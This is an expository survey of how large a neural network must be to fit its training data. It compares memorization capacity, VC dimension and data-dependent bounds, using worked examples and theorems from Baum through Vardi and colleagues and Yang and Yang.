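# How large a neural network must be to fit its training data: memorization capacity and data-dependent bounds

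## What memorization capacity measures

The memorization capacity of a neural network architecture is the largest number of data points that it can fit whatever their positions and labels. *Interpolation with deep neural networks with non-polynomial activations* (2024) traces the idea to work by Thomas Cover in 1965 and lists memory capacity, storage capacity and finite sample expressivity as other names for it. Most theorems instead give a network size that is sufficient to fit $N$ points.

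A data-dependent bound concerns only how large a network must be to fit one particular dataset, and it uses that dataset's geometry and labels. This size can differ from the one based on memorization capacity by a factor of more than three hundred, even for labeled points on a line.

### Networks, datasets and fitting

Here, a dataset is a finite list of $N$ points $x_1,\dots,x_N$ with a label $y_i$ for each. A point is a vector of $d$ numbers, so a grayscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a point in 784 dimensions. The labels come from a small set, often 0 and 1. A labeling assigns a label to every point. With two possible labels, there are $2^N$ labelings, or 1,024 for ten points.

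A feedforward network computes its output in layers, without loops, and each layer is a row of neurons. A neuron multiplies the previous layer's outputs $z$ by weights $w$, adds up the products and a constant $b$ called the bias, and applies a fixed function $\sigma$, called the activation, to the total, giving $\sigma(w\cdot z+b)$. The threshold activation gives 1 if the total is positive and 0 otherwise. The ReLU (rectified linear unit), which is much more common in practice, gives $\max(0,t)$ for a total $t$. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. The width of a network is the number of neurons in a layer, and its depth is the number of layers.

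The network's parameters are its weights and biases, which training adjusts while the architecture (the number of layers, their widths, the activation) stays fixed. A network with $d$ inputs, one hidden layer of $m$ neurons and a single output neuron has $m(d+1)$ parameters in the hidden layer and $m+1$ in the output neuron. "Size" can mean the number of parameters or the number of neurons, and the two can differ greatly. For example, two hidden layers of 200 neurons each have 400 neurons in total, but 40,000 weights connect the two layers. In *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers*, Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018) use "small" for networks with few hidden neurons, and they point out that these networks still have more than $N$ weights.

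Let $\theta$ denote all the parameters and $F_\theta$ the function the network computes with them. The network interpolates the dataset if $F_\theta(x_i)=y_i$ for every $i$. This condition concerns only the $N$ training points, not how well the network generalizes to new data. In *An Exponential Improvement on the Memorization Capacity of Deep Threshold Networks*, Rajput, Papailiopoulos and colleagues (2021) write that they do not believe their results explain anything about generalization.

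### For all, and there exists

An architecture memorizes $N$ points if

$$\forall\, x_1,\dots,x_N\quad \forall\, y_1,\dots,y_N\quad \exists\,\theta:\quad F_\theta(x_i)=y_i \ \text{ for every } i,$$

where the points are distinct, and the memorization capacity is the largest such $N$. The parameters come last in the formula. Nobody requires a single setting of the weights to cope with several labelings at once, and a fresh $\theta$ for each dataset is fine.

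The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is a close relative from learning theory. It is the largest $N$ for which

$$\exists\, x_1,\dots,x_N\quad \forall\, y_1,\dots,y_N\quad \exists\,\theta:\quad F_\theta(x_i)=y_i \ \text{ for every } i.$$

When this holds for a set of points, the architecture "shatters" the set. Yun and colleagues observe that the key difference between the two definitions is the quantifier on the points. Capacity requires the architecture to fit all labelings of every set of $N$ points, while VC dimension requires this for at least one set, so capacity never exceeds VC dimension.

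The instance-specific size is the size of the smallest network that, for some $\theta$, fits one given set of points and labels.

A network's memorization capacity is the largest N such that, for every set of N distinct points and every labeling of them, some choice of weights fits the data. VC dimension also requires the network to fit every labeling, but only for at least one set of N points. The instance-specific size is how large the smallest network that fits a particular dataset must be.

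VC dimension and memorization capacity differ even for a single threshold neuron with two inputs. Such a neuron draws a straight line in the plane and outputs 1 on one side and 0 on the other. If three points form a triangle, lines can produce all eight labelings of them. No set of four points allows all of its labelings, so the VC dimension is 3. The capacity is only 2, because lines can produce every labeling of any two distinct points, but no line can give three collinear points the labels 0, 1, 0 in order. In $d$ dimensions, the neuron's VC dimension is $d+1$, but its capacity is still 2 because it still cannot produce that labeling of collinear points. For the 784-dimensional images above, the VC dimension is 785 and the capacity is 2.

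Three points exactly in a row are arguably an accident that should not determine an architecture's capacity. Most authors therefore limit the "for all" in the definition to admissible points, such as points without special alignments (in "general position") or points that keep a minimum distance from one another. *Interpolation with deep neural networks with non-polynomial activations* takes the first approach and counts only generic data, which excludes a set of measure zero.

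But excluding coincidences does not always close the gap. *Shattering All Sets of K Points in 'General Position' Requires (k-1)/2 Parameters* (Sontag, 1997) proved that, for certain classes of analytic functions with $n$ parameters, there are nonempty open sets of samples of $2n+2$ points that the class cannot shatter. Because these sets are open, the failure persists when the points are moved slightly. ReLU networks, by contrast, can shatter some well-chosen sets with far fewer parameters than points. *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) showed that requiring a minimum distance between points removes most of this discrepancy.

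For some architectures, requiring a fit to every dataset of a given size is too strict. If an image classifier's output does not change when the picture shifts sideways, no parameters can fit both an image and a shifted copy with the opposite label, so its capacity under the definition is at most 1. Dirksen, Finke and Geuchen (2026) note in *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets* that one must at least give shifted copies the same label and count them as one sample.

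Memorization capacity covers all datasets because it describes an architecture before any data arrive. As *Memorization With Neural Nets* (Dirksen, Finke and Genzel, 2024) puts it, "the network architecture comes first and the data comes later". Capacity therefore cannot depend on the data being easy, which makes it useful for comparing architectures or guaranteeing a fit without looking at the dataset. Covering all datasets is also less unrealistic than it sounds, since common image classifiers do fit their training images after the labels are replaced with random ones. The drawback is that the required size has to grow with $N$. If a straight line (or in higher dimensions a hyperplane) separates the two classes, one neuron can fit any number of points, but no bound that covers all datasets can reflect that. In practice, people have the data first and then choose the network size.

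### 1,025 points on a line

Take the points $x_i=i/1024$ for $i=0,1,\dots,1024$, each with label 0 or 1, and a network with one hidden layer of threshold neurons and a threshold output neuron. If the label changes $k$ times as $i$ goes from 0 to 1024, the network needs exactly $k$ hidden neurons to fit the labels.

The network needs at least $k$ hidden neurons to fit labels that change $k$ times along a line, because each hidden neuron computes $\sigma(wx+b)$, which switches at most once as $x$ increases. If neighbors $x_i$ and $x_{i+1}$ have different labels, some hidden neuron must switch between them. Otherwise the output neuron would receive the same inputs for both points and give them the same label. Since a neuron that switches in this gap can't switch in another, each label change needs its own neuron.

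To see that $k$ neurons are enough, place a switch in the middle of every gap where the label changes, at positions $t_1<t_2<\dots<t_k$. If the first label is 0, form the sum

$$S(x)=\sigma(x-t_1)-\sigma(x-t_2)+\sigma(x-t_3)-\cdots$$

The sum $S$ is 0 up to $t_1$, 1 between $t_1$ and $t_2$, then 0 again, and so on. It equals the label at every data point, so the output neuron $\sigma(S-\tfrac12)$ returns the correct label. If the first label is 1, the construction uses $1-S$ in place of $S$.

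So alternating labels 0, 1, 0, 1, … need 1,024 neurons, or 3,073 parameters, while labels that change three times on the same points need 3 neurons, or 10 parameters. For a fixed number of label changes, the size needed does not depend on the number of points, so a million points on a line with three label changes would also need 3 neurons.

The labels of 1,025 points on a line can change at most 1,024 times from one point to the next, so the architecture with 1,024 hidden neurons memorizes the points and the one with 1,023 does not. This agrees with a general result from the early 1990s, recalled by Vardi and colleagues, that $N-1$ threshold neurons in one hidden layer can fit any $N$ points, in any dimension and any arrangement. Capacity and VC dimension coincide on a line because only the order of the points matters, so an architecture that can fit every labeling of one set of $N$ distinct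 points can do the same for any other set of $N$ distinct points.

The alternating labeling is the worst case, but it needs only about twice as many neurons as a typical random labeling. If coin flips decide the labels, about half of the 1,024 gaps show a change, and the network needs roughly 512 neurons. Labels with some order in them need far fewer. A network that is too small does badly on the alternating labels. Three neurons divide the line into at most four stretches, so at least 511 of the 1,025 answers are wrong, about as many as with guessing.

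The count of 1,024 depends on this kind of network as well as on this labeling. Adding more layers of threshold neurons does not reduce the number needed in the first layer, because if two points produce the same outputs there, every later layer also gives the same outputs for both. Rajput and colleagues use the same observation in higher dimensions, where each first-layer neuron defines a hyperplane and any two points with different labels must have at least one of these hyperplanes between them.

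Unlike a threshold neuron, a ReLU neuron passes on the amount by which its total exceeds zero, and deep networks can exploit this. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, uses a "mirror map" that equals $2x$ on the left half of the interval from 0 to 1 and $2(1-x)$ on the right half. It folds the interval in two and stretches it back to full length. Two layers of at most two ReLU neurons compute one fold. Ten folds in a row produce a zigzag with 512 peaks that is 0 at every even-numbered point of the example and 1 at every odd-numbered one. At most 40 neurons therefore do what takes 1,024 in a single layer of threshold neurons. In Telgarsky's analysis, this is possible because adding sawtooth functions adds up their numbers of pieces, whereas composing them can multiply those numbers. The construction relies on the regular alternation of the labels and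 offers no comparable reduction in size for coin-flip labels. The size a dataset needs therefore always depends on the family of networks, and a labeling that is the hardest possible for one family may be easy for another.

### What a worst-case theorem implies for one dataset

If a theorem guarantees that size $S$ suffices for every dataset of $N$ points, perhaps under a condition such as a minimum distance between points, then any one dataset that meets the condition needs at most $S$. Sometimes that is all one wants to know. But the theorem doesn't show how far below $S$ the true requirement lies. In the line example, the guarantee is 1,024 neurons, while the labels with three changes need only 3.

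A theorem that some dataset of $N$ points needs a network of size $S$ does not imply that any other dataset does. For example, Yun and colleagues prove that for a network with one hidden layer of fewer than $N-2$ ReLU neurons, there is a dataset of $N$ points that it cannot fit. With $N=1{,}025$, there is therefore a dataset that a network of 1,022 ReLU neurons cannot fit. But six ReLU neurons can fit the labels with three changes, using two for the ramp at each change.

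Eric Baum showed in 1988 that for some sets of $n$ points in $d$ dimensions, any threshold network needs at least $n/d$ neurons in its first layer to memorize them. Rajput and colleagues point out that the points in his construction are only a distance of order $1/n$ apart when the data is scaled to fit in a ball of radius 1, and that a network may need fewer first-layer neurons when the points are farther apart.

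In an abstract, the claim that a certain width is necessary for memorizing $N$ points means that an architecture needs that width to be able to memorize every admissible set of $N$ points. It does not imply that a network must be that wide to fit one particular set of $N$ points.

Bounds from VC dimension fall in between. If $N$ exceeds the VC dimension of an architecture, then for *every* placement of $N$ points there is some labeling the architecture cannot produce. This holds for the actual training points, but their actual labels may well be ones the architecture can produce. The argument also has a weakness as a bound on capacity, which Yang and Yang (2026) point out in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*. It uses only the existence of one shattered set, whereas an architecture that memorizes $N$ points must shatter every admissible set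 of $N$ points.

Nearly all these theorems use O-notation. A size of $O(f(N))$ is at most a constant times $f(N)$, $\Omega(f(N))$ is at least a constant times $f(N)$, and $\Theta(f(N))$ is both. A tilde, as in $\tilde O$, means that the bound also omits logarithmic factors. The notation is useful for comparing growth rates, but it doesn't give a specific size. For a million points, $O(\sqrt N)$ could mean 1,000 parameters or 50,000, depending on a constant that many papers don't compute.

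A proof that a particular dataset needs a network of a certain size must use properties of that dataset. For points on a line, one can use the number of label changes. No argument this simple is available in higher dimensions, because many hyperplanes can separate the same two points and one hyperplane can separate many pairs at once.

### The interpolation threshold

The interpolation threshold is the size at which a network in a growing family, such as one-hidden-layer networks of increasing width, can first fit all of a given training set. For the points on a line and threshold neurons, it is $k$, the number of label changes.

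Predicting the smallest size at which a network can fit its training data helps in designing small models for settings with limited resources, as Yang and Yang mention. The error on new data also often starts to fall a second time as a model grows past this threshold, an effect known as double descent. Dirksen and colleagues give this as their reason for wanting to know the size at which a network can interpolate. Their coauthor Patrick Finke, in his January 2026 doctoral thesis *Memorization capacity and robustness of neural networks*, describes the threshold as the beginning of the over-parameterized regime, in which very large networks perform remarkably well.

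Memorization capacity gives an upper estimate of the threshold, because the smallest architecture that memorizes $N$ points is at least as large as the threshold for any admissible dataset of $N$ points in the same family. Finke calls such estimates "overly pessimistic", and for points on the line with three label changes, the estimate is about 340 times too high.

The threshold defined here is the smallest size at which suitable parameters exist. Training may fail to find them even when they exist, so the size at which a training run first fits all its data can be well above the threshold. Vardi and colleagues proved that a ReLU network with far fewer parameters than data points can fit any well-separated dataset, but left open whether standard training methods can find such a network.

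## Theorems that cover every dataset of N points

In 1988, the best guarantee for fitting every set of $N$ points required roughly $N$ parameters. Since 2021, theorems have shown that roughly $\sqrt N$ parameters are enough for ReLU networks, as long as no two points lie too close together. The theorems that lowered the count differ in the activation function, in whether they save neurons or parameters, and in which sets of points they allow. This section compares them using $N=2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$ grayscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, so $d=784$, each with one of two labels.

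### Fewer neurons

Baum (1988) proved in *On the capabilities of multilayer perceptrons* that one hidden layer of $\lceil N/d\rceil$ threshold neurons can produce any two-class labeling of $N$ points in general position, which here means that no hyperplane passes through more than $d$ of them. The construction extends the switches on a line from the previous section. Divide the smaller class, which has at most $N/2$ points, into batches of $d$. Each batch lies on a hyperplane that misses all the other points. Two parallel threshold neurons, one just on either side of this hyperplane, mark out a slab thin enough to contain only that batch, and the output neuron returns 1 inside any of the slabs. This takes two neurons for every $d$ points of the smaller class, or about $N/d$ in total. For the images, the network needs 1,338 neurons and about 1.05 million parameters, or one parameter per image.

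General position is easy to violate. If one corner pixel is black in every image, all the points lie in a single hyperplane. For points in arbitrary position, the guarantee again requires $N-1$ threshold neurons. Each neuron has one weight for each of the 784 inputs, so the network has 822 million weights.

Baum also showed that a network with one hidden layer needs at least $N/d$ hidden neurons to fit every labeling, so using fewer neurons requires more layers. He used a counting theorem of Cover's to prove that a threshold network needs at least about $N/\log_2 N$ weights. This argument bounds the number of weights but not the number of neurons, so Baum suggested that two hidden layers with $O(N)$ weights might need only $O(\sqrt N)$ threshold neurons if the points avoid awkward arrangements, as with binary vectors or points drawn at random from a bounded region.

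For ReLU networks, $O(\sqrt N)$ neurons are enough to fit any $N$ distinct points. A simpler construction uses one hidden layer of $N$ neurons. It projects the points onto a direction in which no two coincide, then fits a piecewise linear graph through the labels, with one neuron per piece. All the neurons share the direction, so the network has only $2N+d$ parameters, or 2.1 million for the images. Yun and colleagues proved that two hidden layers of $2\sqrt N$ neurons each also suffice, which means 2,048 neurons per layer for the images. Each layer then has one neuron for every 512 points, and they chose the weights so that every point activates its own combination of neurons. They also proved that two layers of 723 neurons each are too few for some dataset of this size. The width that two equal layers need to fit every such dataset is therefore between 724 and 2,048, an unusually precise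 range for this field. Their network has fewer neurons than the one-layer network but more parameters, about 5.8 million.

Baum's question, about threshold neurons, took longer to answer. Threshold neurons don't pass on the strength of their signal. Assuming only that the points are distinct is not enough for them, because points on a line need one first-layer neuron for every change of label. Vershynin (2020), in *Memory Capacity of Neural Networks with Threshold and Rectified Linear Unit Activations*, answered the question positively for points of length 1 that are at least $\delta$ apart. He calls this "almost" an answer because of these conditions and some logarithmic factors. His first two layers have random weights and high biases, so each neuron outputs 1 for only a few points. The resulting binary vectors are nearly perpendicular, which makes them easy for the remaining layers to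 label.

Vershynin's result uses $e^{1/\delta^2}+\sqrt N$ neurons, up to logarithmic factors, where $\delta$ is the minimum distance between data points. The exponential term hardly matters for random unit vectors in 784 dimensions, which are about 1.4 apart, but at $\delta=1/64$ it has 1,779 digits.

Rajput and colleagues brought the exponential term down to about $1/\delta$, and they no longer require points of length 1. Their first layer consists of random hyperplanes through the origin. Such a hyperplane passes between two points whose directions differ by an angle $\delta$ with probability at least $\delta/2\pi$, so $m$ hyperplanes all miss a given pair with probability at most $(1-\delta/2\pi)^m$. There are $N(N-1)/2$ pairs. As soon as

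$$\frac{N(N-1)}{2}\left(1-\frac{\delta}{2\pi}\right)^m<1,$$

some choice of $m$ hyperplanes separates all the pairs at once. For the images and $\delta=1/64$, this happens at about 10,900 neurons. Every image then has its own binary code. The next layers compress the codes to $O(\log N)$ bits and expand them again into vectors that are linearly independent in groups of roughly $\sqrt N$. A single neuron can give any labels to such a group, so about $\sqrt N$ neurons finish the job.

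Rajput and colleagues also found separated datasets for which the first layer needs about $1/\sqrt\delta$ neurons. The worst-case dependence on distance is therefore between $1/\sqrt\delta$ and $1/\delta$, up to logarithmic factors.

### Fewer parameters than points

None of these constructions uses substantially fewer parameters than there are points. Threshold networks cannot do much better, because a threshold network with $P$ parameters has VC dimension $O(P\log P)$. An architecture that memorizes every dataset of $N$ points has VC dimension at least $N$, so $P$ must be at least of order $N/\log N$.

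The lower bound on the number of parameters is weaker for ReLU networks. Goldberg and Jerrum proved in 1995 that the VC dimension of a ReLU network with $P$ parameters is at most a constant times $P^2$. If the architecture memorizes $N$ points, then $N\le cP^2$, so $P\ge\sqrt{N/c}$. For the images, $\sqrt N$ is 1,024.

Only very deep networks can come near this limit. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) proves that the VC dimension of ReLU networks with $L$ layers is at most of order $PL\log P$, and that this is the right order unless the depth is nearly as large as the number of parameters. If the depth stays constant as $N$ grows, $P$ must again be at least of order $N/\log N$. A VC dimension of order $P^2$ is possible only if $L$ grows in proportion to $P$, as it does in a network of constant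 width.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved the first guarantee in which the number of parameters grows more slowly than $N$, in *Provable Memorization via Deep Neural Networks using Sub-linear Parameters*. Their separation condition is that the largest distance between two points of the dataset is less than $\Delta$ times the smallest. For a fixed input dimension and a fixed number of classes, $O(N^{2/3}+\log\Delta)$ parameters are then sufficient, even in a network of width 3.

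The condition on $\Delta$ is mild because only the logarithm of $\Delta$ matters. Two different digital images differ by at least one brightness level in some pixel and at most by the full range in every pixel. For ImageNet, a standard collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes, this gives $\log_2\Delta<17$. Park and colleagues calculate that 0.7 million parameters are enough to classify all of ImageNet's training images correctly. This is 70 times $N^{2/3}$, which is 10,000 for a million images, and the difference comes from the constants and the other terms.

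Vardi and colleagues closed the gap between $N^{2/3}$ and $\sqrt N$. Take $N$ points in $d$ dimensions with length at most $r$, pairwise distance at least $\delta$ and labels from $C$ classes. A ReLU network of width 12 can fit them with depth

$$O\!\left(\sqrt{N\log N}+\sqrt{\frac{N}{\log N}}\cdot\max\{\log R,\log C\}\right),\qquad R=10\,rN^2\delta^{-1}\sqrt{\pi d}.$$

If $r$, $1/\delta$ and $C$ grow no faster than some power of $N$, this is $O(\sqrt{N\log N})$ parameters, plus $d$ for the connections to the input. The lower bound from VC dimension is $\sqrt N$, so the two bounds differ by a factor of only $\sqrt{\log N}$.

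| Result | Activation | Condition on the points | Neurons | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baum | threshold | general position | $N/d$ | $N$ |
| Yun and colleagues | ReLU | distinct | $\sqrt N$ | $N+d\sqrt N$ |
| Vershynin | threshold or ReLU | length 1, distance at least $\delta$ | $e^{1/\delta^2}+\sqrt N$ | $e^{1/\delta^2}(d+\sqrt N)+N$ |
| Rajput and colleagues | threshold | distance at least $\delta$ in the unit ball | $1/\delta+\sqrt N$ | $d/\delta+N$ |
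| Park and colleagues | sigmoid or ReLU | largest distance less than $\Delta$ times the smallest | $N^{2/3}+\log\Delta$ | $d+N^{2/3}+\log\Delta$ |
| Vardi and colleagues | ReLU | length at most $r$, distance at least $\delta$ | $\sqrt N$ | $d+\sqrt N$ |

The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. In the last row, this includes the factor $\log R$, which contains the separation.

### Packing 229 images into one weight

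The network of Vardi and colleagues stores the dataset in its weights. It projects the points onto a line, finds the block of the line that contains the input, and reads the label from a very long number stored for that block.

The first stage is a single neuron that computes a projection $v\cdot x+b$. Two different points could project to nearly the same value. However, a random direction shrinks the distance between a given pair by more than a factor of $N^2\sqrt{\pi d/8}$ rarely enough that, with fewer than $N^2/2$ pairs, some unit vector $v$ avoids this for every pair. Multiplying the projection by a large constant and choosing $b$ to shift it then places the points at least 2 apart, all between 0 and $R$.

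Suppose the images fit in a ball of radius 1 and no two are closer than $\delta = 1/64$. Then $R$ is about $3.5\times10^{16}$, and the integer part of each point's position takes 55 binary digits. If we know only that no two images are identical, $\delta$ might be as small as $1/7{,}140$, and 62 digits are enough.

For the second stage, we sort the points along the line and cut them into $\sqrt{N\log_2 N}\approx4{,}580$ blocks of $\sqrt{N/\log_2 N}\approx229$ points. We compute two integers for each block in advance. The first, $u$, consists of the block's 229 integer parts written one after another in $229\times55=12{,}595$ binary digits. The second, $w$, contains the 229 labels in the same order, with one digit each. The network has to map a position $x$ to the triple $(x,u,w)$ for the block containing $x$. As a function of $x$, $u$ is constant on each block and changes only in the gaps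 between blocks. It is piecewise linear with two corners per gap, so a ReLU network of constant width can compute it with a number of layers proportional to the number of blocks.

A block of three points with integer parts 5, 9 and 12 and labels 1, 0 and 1 illustrates the third stage. With four binary digits per point, $u$ is 0101 1001 1100 and $w$ is 101. For an input at 9.3, the network reads the first four digits of $u$ and gets 5, which doesn't match. It reads the next four and gets 9, which matches because the input is between 9 and 10, so it outputs the second digit of $w$, which is 0. The last entry, 12, doesn't match and adds nothing to the output.

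A ReLU network can extract binary digits by repeated doubling. Suppose $u$ is scaled to a binary fraction $0.b_1b_2b_3\dots$. Doubling it moves every digit one place to the left, which puts $b_1$ in front of the point, and the network copies $b_1$ and subtracts it. The digit $b_1$ is 0 if the fraction before doubling is below $1/2$, and 1 otherwise. ReLU neurons can't jump from 0 to 1, but the fraction has only 12,595 digits, so it can't fall in a tiny interval just below $1/2$. The network can therefore use a very steep ramp across that interval in place of a jump. Vardi and colleagues adapt Telgarsky's folding map, the one that produces the zigzag on a line, which also doubles the fraction at each step.

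The spacing of 2 from the first stage matters for the matching. The test for "between 9 and 10" has to be continuous, so it needs a ramp half a unit wide on each side. If the points were only 1 apart, a neighboring point could land on a ramp and get a fraction of the wrong label.

The square root comes from balancing the steps spent finding the right block against the steps spent reading its points. With $B$ blocks, the search takes about $B$ steps and reading the block's $N/B$ points takes about $55N/B$. The total is about 17,200 steps with $B=4{,}580$, and its minimum is about 15,200, at about 7,600 blocks of 138 points. Yang and Yang choose the block size this way for their constant-width networks, which need less depth than those of Vardi and colleagues when the points are very close together or there are very many labels.

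These figures ignore constants, which matter at this scale. A fully connected layer of width 12 has 156 parameters, so 17,200 layers would have about 2.7 million, more than the 2.1 million of the simple network with one neuron per point. Vardi and colleagues count only nonzero weights and say they preferred a simple proof to small constants. They suspect that width 3 is possible, which would reduce the estimate to about 206,000. At large $N$, the deep network has the advantage even at width 12. For $2^{40}$ points, or about a trillion, it would have about 3.5 billion parameters, compared with 2.2 trillion for the simple network.

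The other drawback is that each weight needs about 12,600 bits, compared with 32 for a single-precision number. Vardi and colleagues prove that any network that can fit every dataset of N points with far fewer than N parameters must have weights with many bits.

The construction also works with only about $L$ layers. It splits the dataset into $N/L^2$ parts of $L^2$ points, builds a narrow network for each part that outputs 0 on all the other points, and adds up the outputs. This takes about $N/L$ parameters, which matches the lower bound for depth $L$ up to logarithmic factors.

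### Sontag's theorem and the distance between points

Sontag proved in 1997 that an architecture needs at least $(k-1)/2$ parameters to shatter every set of $k$ points in general position. For the images, that is more than 524,000 parameters. This seems at first to contradict the claim that a network with on the order of $\sqrt N$ parameters can fit $N$ points.

In *Remarks on Interpolation and Recognition Using Neural Nets*, Sontag had asked whether every set of $k$ points has a shattered set arbitrarily close to it. For networks with fewer than $(k-1)/2$ parameters, the answer is no, because the sets they cannot shatter fill whole regions. Requiring the points to be in general position does not change this, since almost every set in such a region is already in general position.

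The two theorems are compatible because they choose the network and the distance in different orders. Sontag fixes the network and then finds a region of datasets that it cannot shatter, with no limit on how close together their points are. Vardi and colleagues fix $\delta$ and then build a network that fits every dataset whose points are at least $\delta$ apart. If Sontag's theorem is applied to this network, every dataset in the resulting region must have two points closer than $\delta$. A smaller $\delta$ would admit some of these datasets, so the network would have to grow. In the construction, halving $\delta$ adds one binary digit per point, or 229 per block. Once every point takes about 4,580 digits, the estimate reaches $N$ and the construction no longer reduces the network's size.

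The separation assumption makes the guaranteed size depend on the geometry of the data, but only through one measurable quantity, the distance $\delta$ between the two closest points. This is a crude measure, because a single close pair makes $\delta$ small even if the two points have the same label and all the others are far apart. For ReLU networks, $\delta$ enters the bound through a logarithm, so such a pair adds little to the guaranteed size. In the threshold network of Rajput and colleagues, the first layer grows like $1/\delta$, so the same pair could make the network much larger.

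Siegel (2024), in *Sharp Lower Bounds on Interpolation by Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that there is a constant $c$ such that, if $\delta<e^{-cN}$, a ReLU network needs at least $N/6$ parameters to shatter every $\delta$-separated set of $N$ points in the unit ball. Since $O(N)$ parameters are always enough, the minimum number of parameters for such small $\delta$ is of order $N$.

The proof uses a very fine grid of $T$ points on a line. For any choice of $N/2$ pairs of neighboring grid points, with opposite labels within each pair, some setting of the weights must make the network change its label within every pair. The output of a ReLU network along a line changes sign only a limited number of times, so one setting can fit only a limited number of these choices. Describing the positions of the pairs takes about $\frac N2\log T$ bits. The number of bits needed to describe the sign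 patterns that $P$ parameters can produce on the grid grows with $T$ only like $P\log T$. On a fine enough grid, the $\log T$ terms dominate, so $P$ must be at least a fixed fraction of $N$.

With $c=1$ and the million images, the distance $e^{-cN}$ would have about 455,000 zeros after the decimal point. The usual 64-bit number format can't represent a distance that small, so for stored data Siegel's theorem mainly shows where the guarantees stop working.

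### Closer points and more labels

Yang and Yang cover the range between ordinary and exponentially small distances. For a fixed input dimension, they construct ReLU networks of width $W$ and depth $L$ that fit every $\delta$-separated dataset in the unit ball with $C$ classes, where

$$W^2L^2\log W=O\big(N(\log(1/\delta)+\log C)\big).$$

The product $WL$ is the number of neurons, and $W^2L$ is roughly the number of parameters. The formula thus limits the number of neurons to about $\sqrt N$, up to logarithms, when $1/\delta$ and $C$ are at most powers of $N$, whether the network is narrow and deep or wider and shallower. The wider networks read several points of a block in parallel. With all constants set to 1, a network of width 2 and depth 3,800 could fit the images with about 15,000 parameters, and one of width 32 and depth 106 could fit them with about 109,000. The wider network has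 fewer neurons but about seven times as many parameters.

Their lower bound on the number of parameters is

$$W^2L\ \ge\ c\,\min\big\{N,\ \log(1/\delta)+\sqrt{N\log C}\big\}$$

for some constant $c$. With two labels and constant width, their upper bound is of order $\sqrt{N\log(1/\delta)}$. The two can be compared for $N=2^{20}$, with logarithms to base 2 and all constants set to 1:

| $\log_2(1/\delta)$ | Parameters that suffice | Parameters that some dataset needs |
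|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4,580 | 1,044 |
| 1,024 | 32,768 | 2,048 |
| 32,768 | 185,364 | 33,792 |
| 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

The bounds nearly meet when $\delta$ is a power of $1/N$, and they meet when $\delta$ is exponentially small, as Siegel's result requires. The gap is widest when $\log(1/\delta)$ is about $\sqrt N$, where the upper bound is of order $N^{3/4}$ and the lower bound is of order $\sqrt N$. They differ by a factor of 16 in this example. The first row is the relevant one for datasets stored on computers.

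The number of classes also enters only through its logarithm, because a label from $C$ classes takes about $\log_2 C$ binary digits in the long weight $w$. This fails when the labels can be any real numbers in an interval, since a finite string of digits cannot store every such label exactly. Yang and Yang recall an argument that order $N$ parameters are then necessary at any separation. The possible lists of $N$ labels fill an $N$-dimensional cube, and a network with $P$ parameters can reach only a set of dimension at most $P$. Fitting real labels within an error $\varepsilon$ takes far fewer parameters, because one can divide the interval into about $1/\varepsilon$ classes, and the number of parameters then grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

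### Robust and smooth interpolation

Interpolation requires the correct label only at the training points, whereas robust memorization requires it everywhere within a distance $\mu$ of each one. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, express the network size in terms of the ratio $\rho$ between $\mu$ and half the smallest distance between points with different labels, so $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1. Up to logarithmic factors, $\sqrt N$ parameters are still enough if $\rho\le1/(5N\sqrt d)$, which for the images is less than one part in a hundred million. The sufficient size rises for larger $\rho$, and is of order $Nd^2\rho^4$ when $\rho>1/(5\sqrt d)$. With $\rho=1/2$, this is about 40 billion parameters for the images if one ignores constants. The corresponding lower bound is only about 156,000, so the number of parameters needed at this level of robustness is very uncertain.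 Part of the lower bound is explicit. For some dataset, the first hidden layer must have at least $\rho^2\min\{N-1,d\}$ neurons, which is 196 in this case.

Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke's "universal law of robustness" from 2021 concerns smoothness, measured by the Lipschitz constant, the largest rate at which a function's output can change as its input moves. For noisy labels and points from a broad class of high-dimensional distributions, including Gaussian ones, they proved that a function with $P$ parameters that fits the training data more closely than the noise level almost always has a Lipschitz constant of at least order $\sqrt{Nd/P}$. Keeping this constant bounded as the data grow therefore takes at least order $Nd$ parameters, $d$ times the classical count of one parameter per point for interpolation. The law assumes that the parameters' magnitudes are at most polynomial in $N$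 and $d$, which excludes weights like the 12,600-bit integers above. Unlike the lower bounds from VC dimension, it applies to typical random datasets, not just the worst one. For $2^{20}$ points (about a million) that vary in all 784 dimensions, $Nd$ is about 822 million.

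## Counting the labelings a network can fit

The lower bounds so far concern the hardest dataset of each size. A counting argument shows that, on any set of points, almost every labeling takes nearly as many bits of weights to fit as the hardest one.

### 900 bits for 1,000 labels

Suppose the parameters of an architecture hold $B$ bits in total. There are $2^B$ ways to set these bits, so the architecture can compute at most $2^B$ different functions, whatever method chooses the weights. Now take any $N$ points. Each function gives them one labeling, so the architecture can produce at most $2^B$ of the $2^N$ labelings, which is a fraction of at most

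$$\frac{2^B}{2^N}=2^{B-N}.$$

With 1,000 points and 900 bits, a network can fit at most a fraction $2^{-100}$ of the labelings, or less than one in $10^{30}$. Fitting all of them takes at least 1,000 bits, and fitting one in every thousand takes at least 991.

This calculation does not depend on the positions of the points. Coin-flip labels require about one bit each whether the points are far apart or in neat clusters. If a much smaller network fits a dataset, the labels must therefore belong to a tiny minority of all labelings. For example, about 357 million labelings of the 1,025 points on a line have exactly three changes, so 29 bits are enough to specify one of them, compared with 1,025 bits for an arbitrary labeling.

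The argument assumes that the architecture doesn't depend on the labels. If it did, its shape could encode information about them, and the bits that describe the shape would count toward $B$. The argument also proves that nearly all labelings are hard to fit, but it doesn't prove this for any particular labeling.

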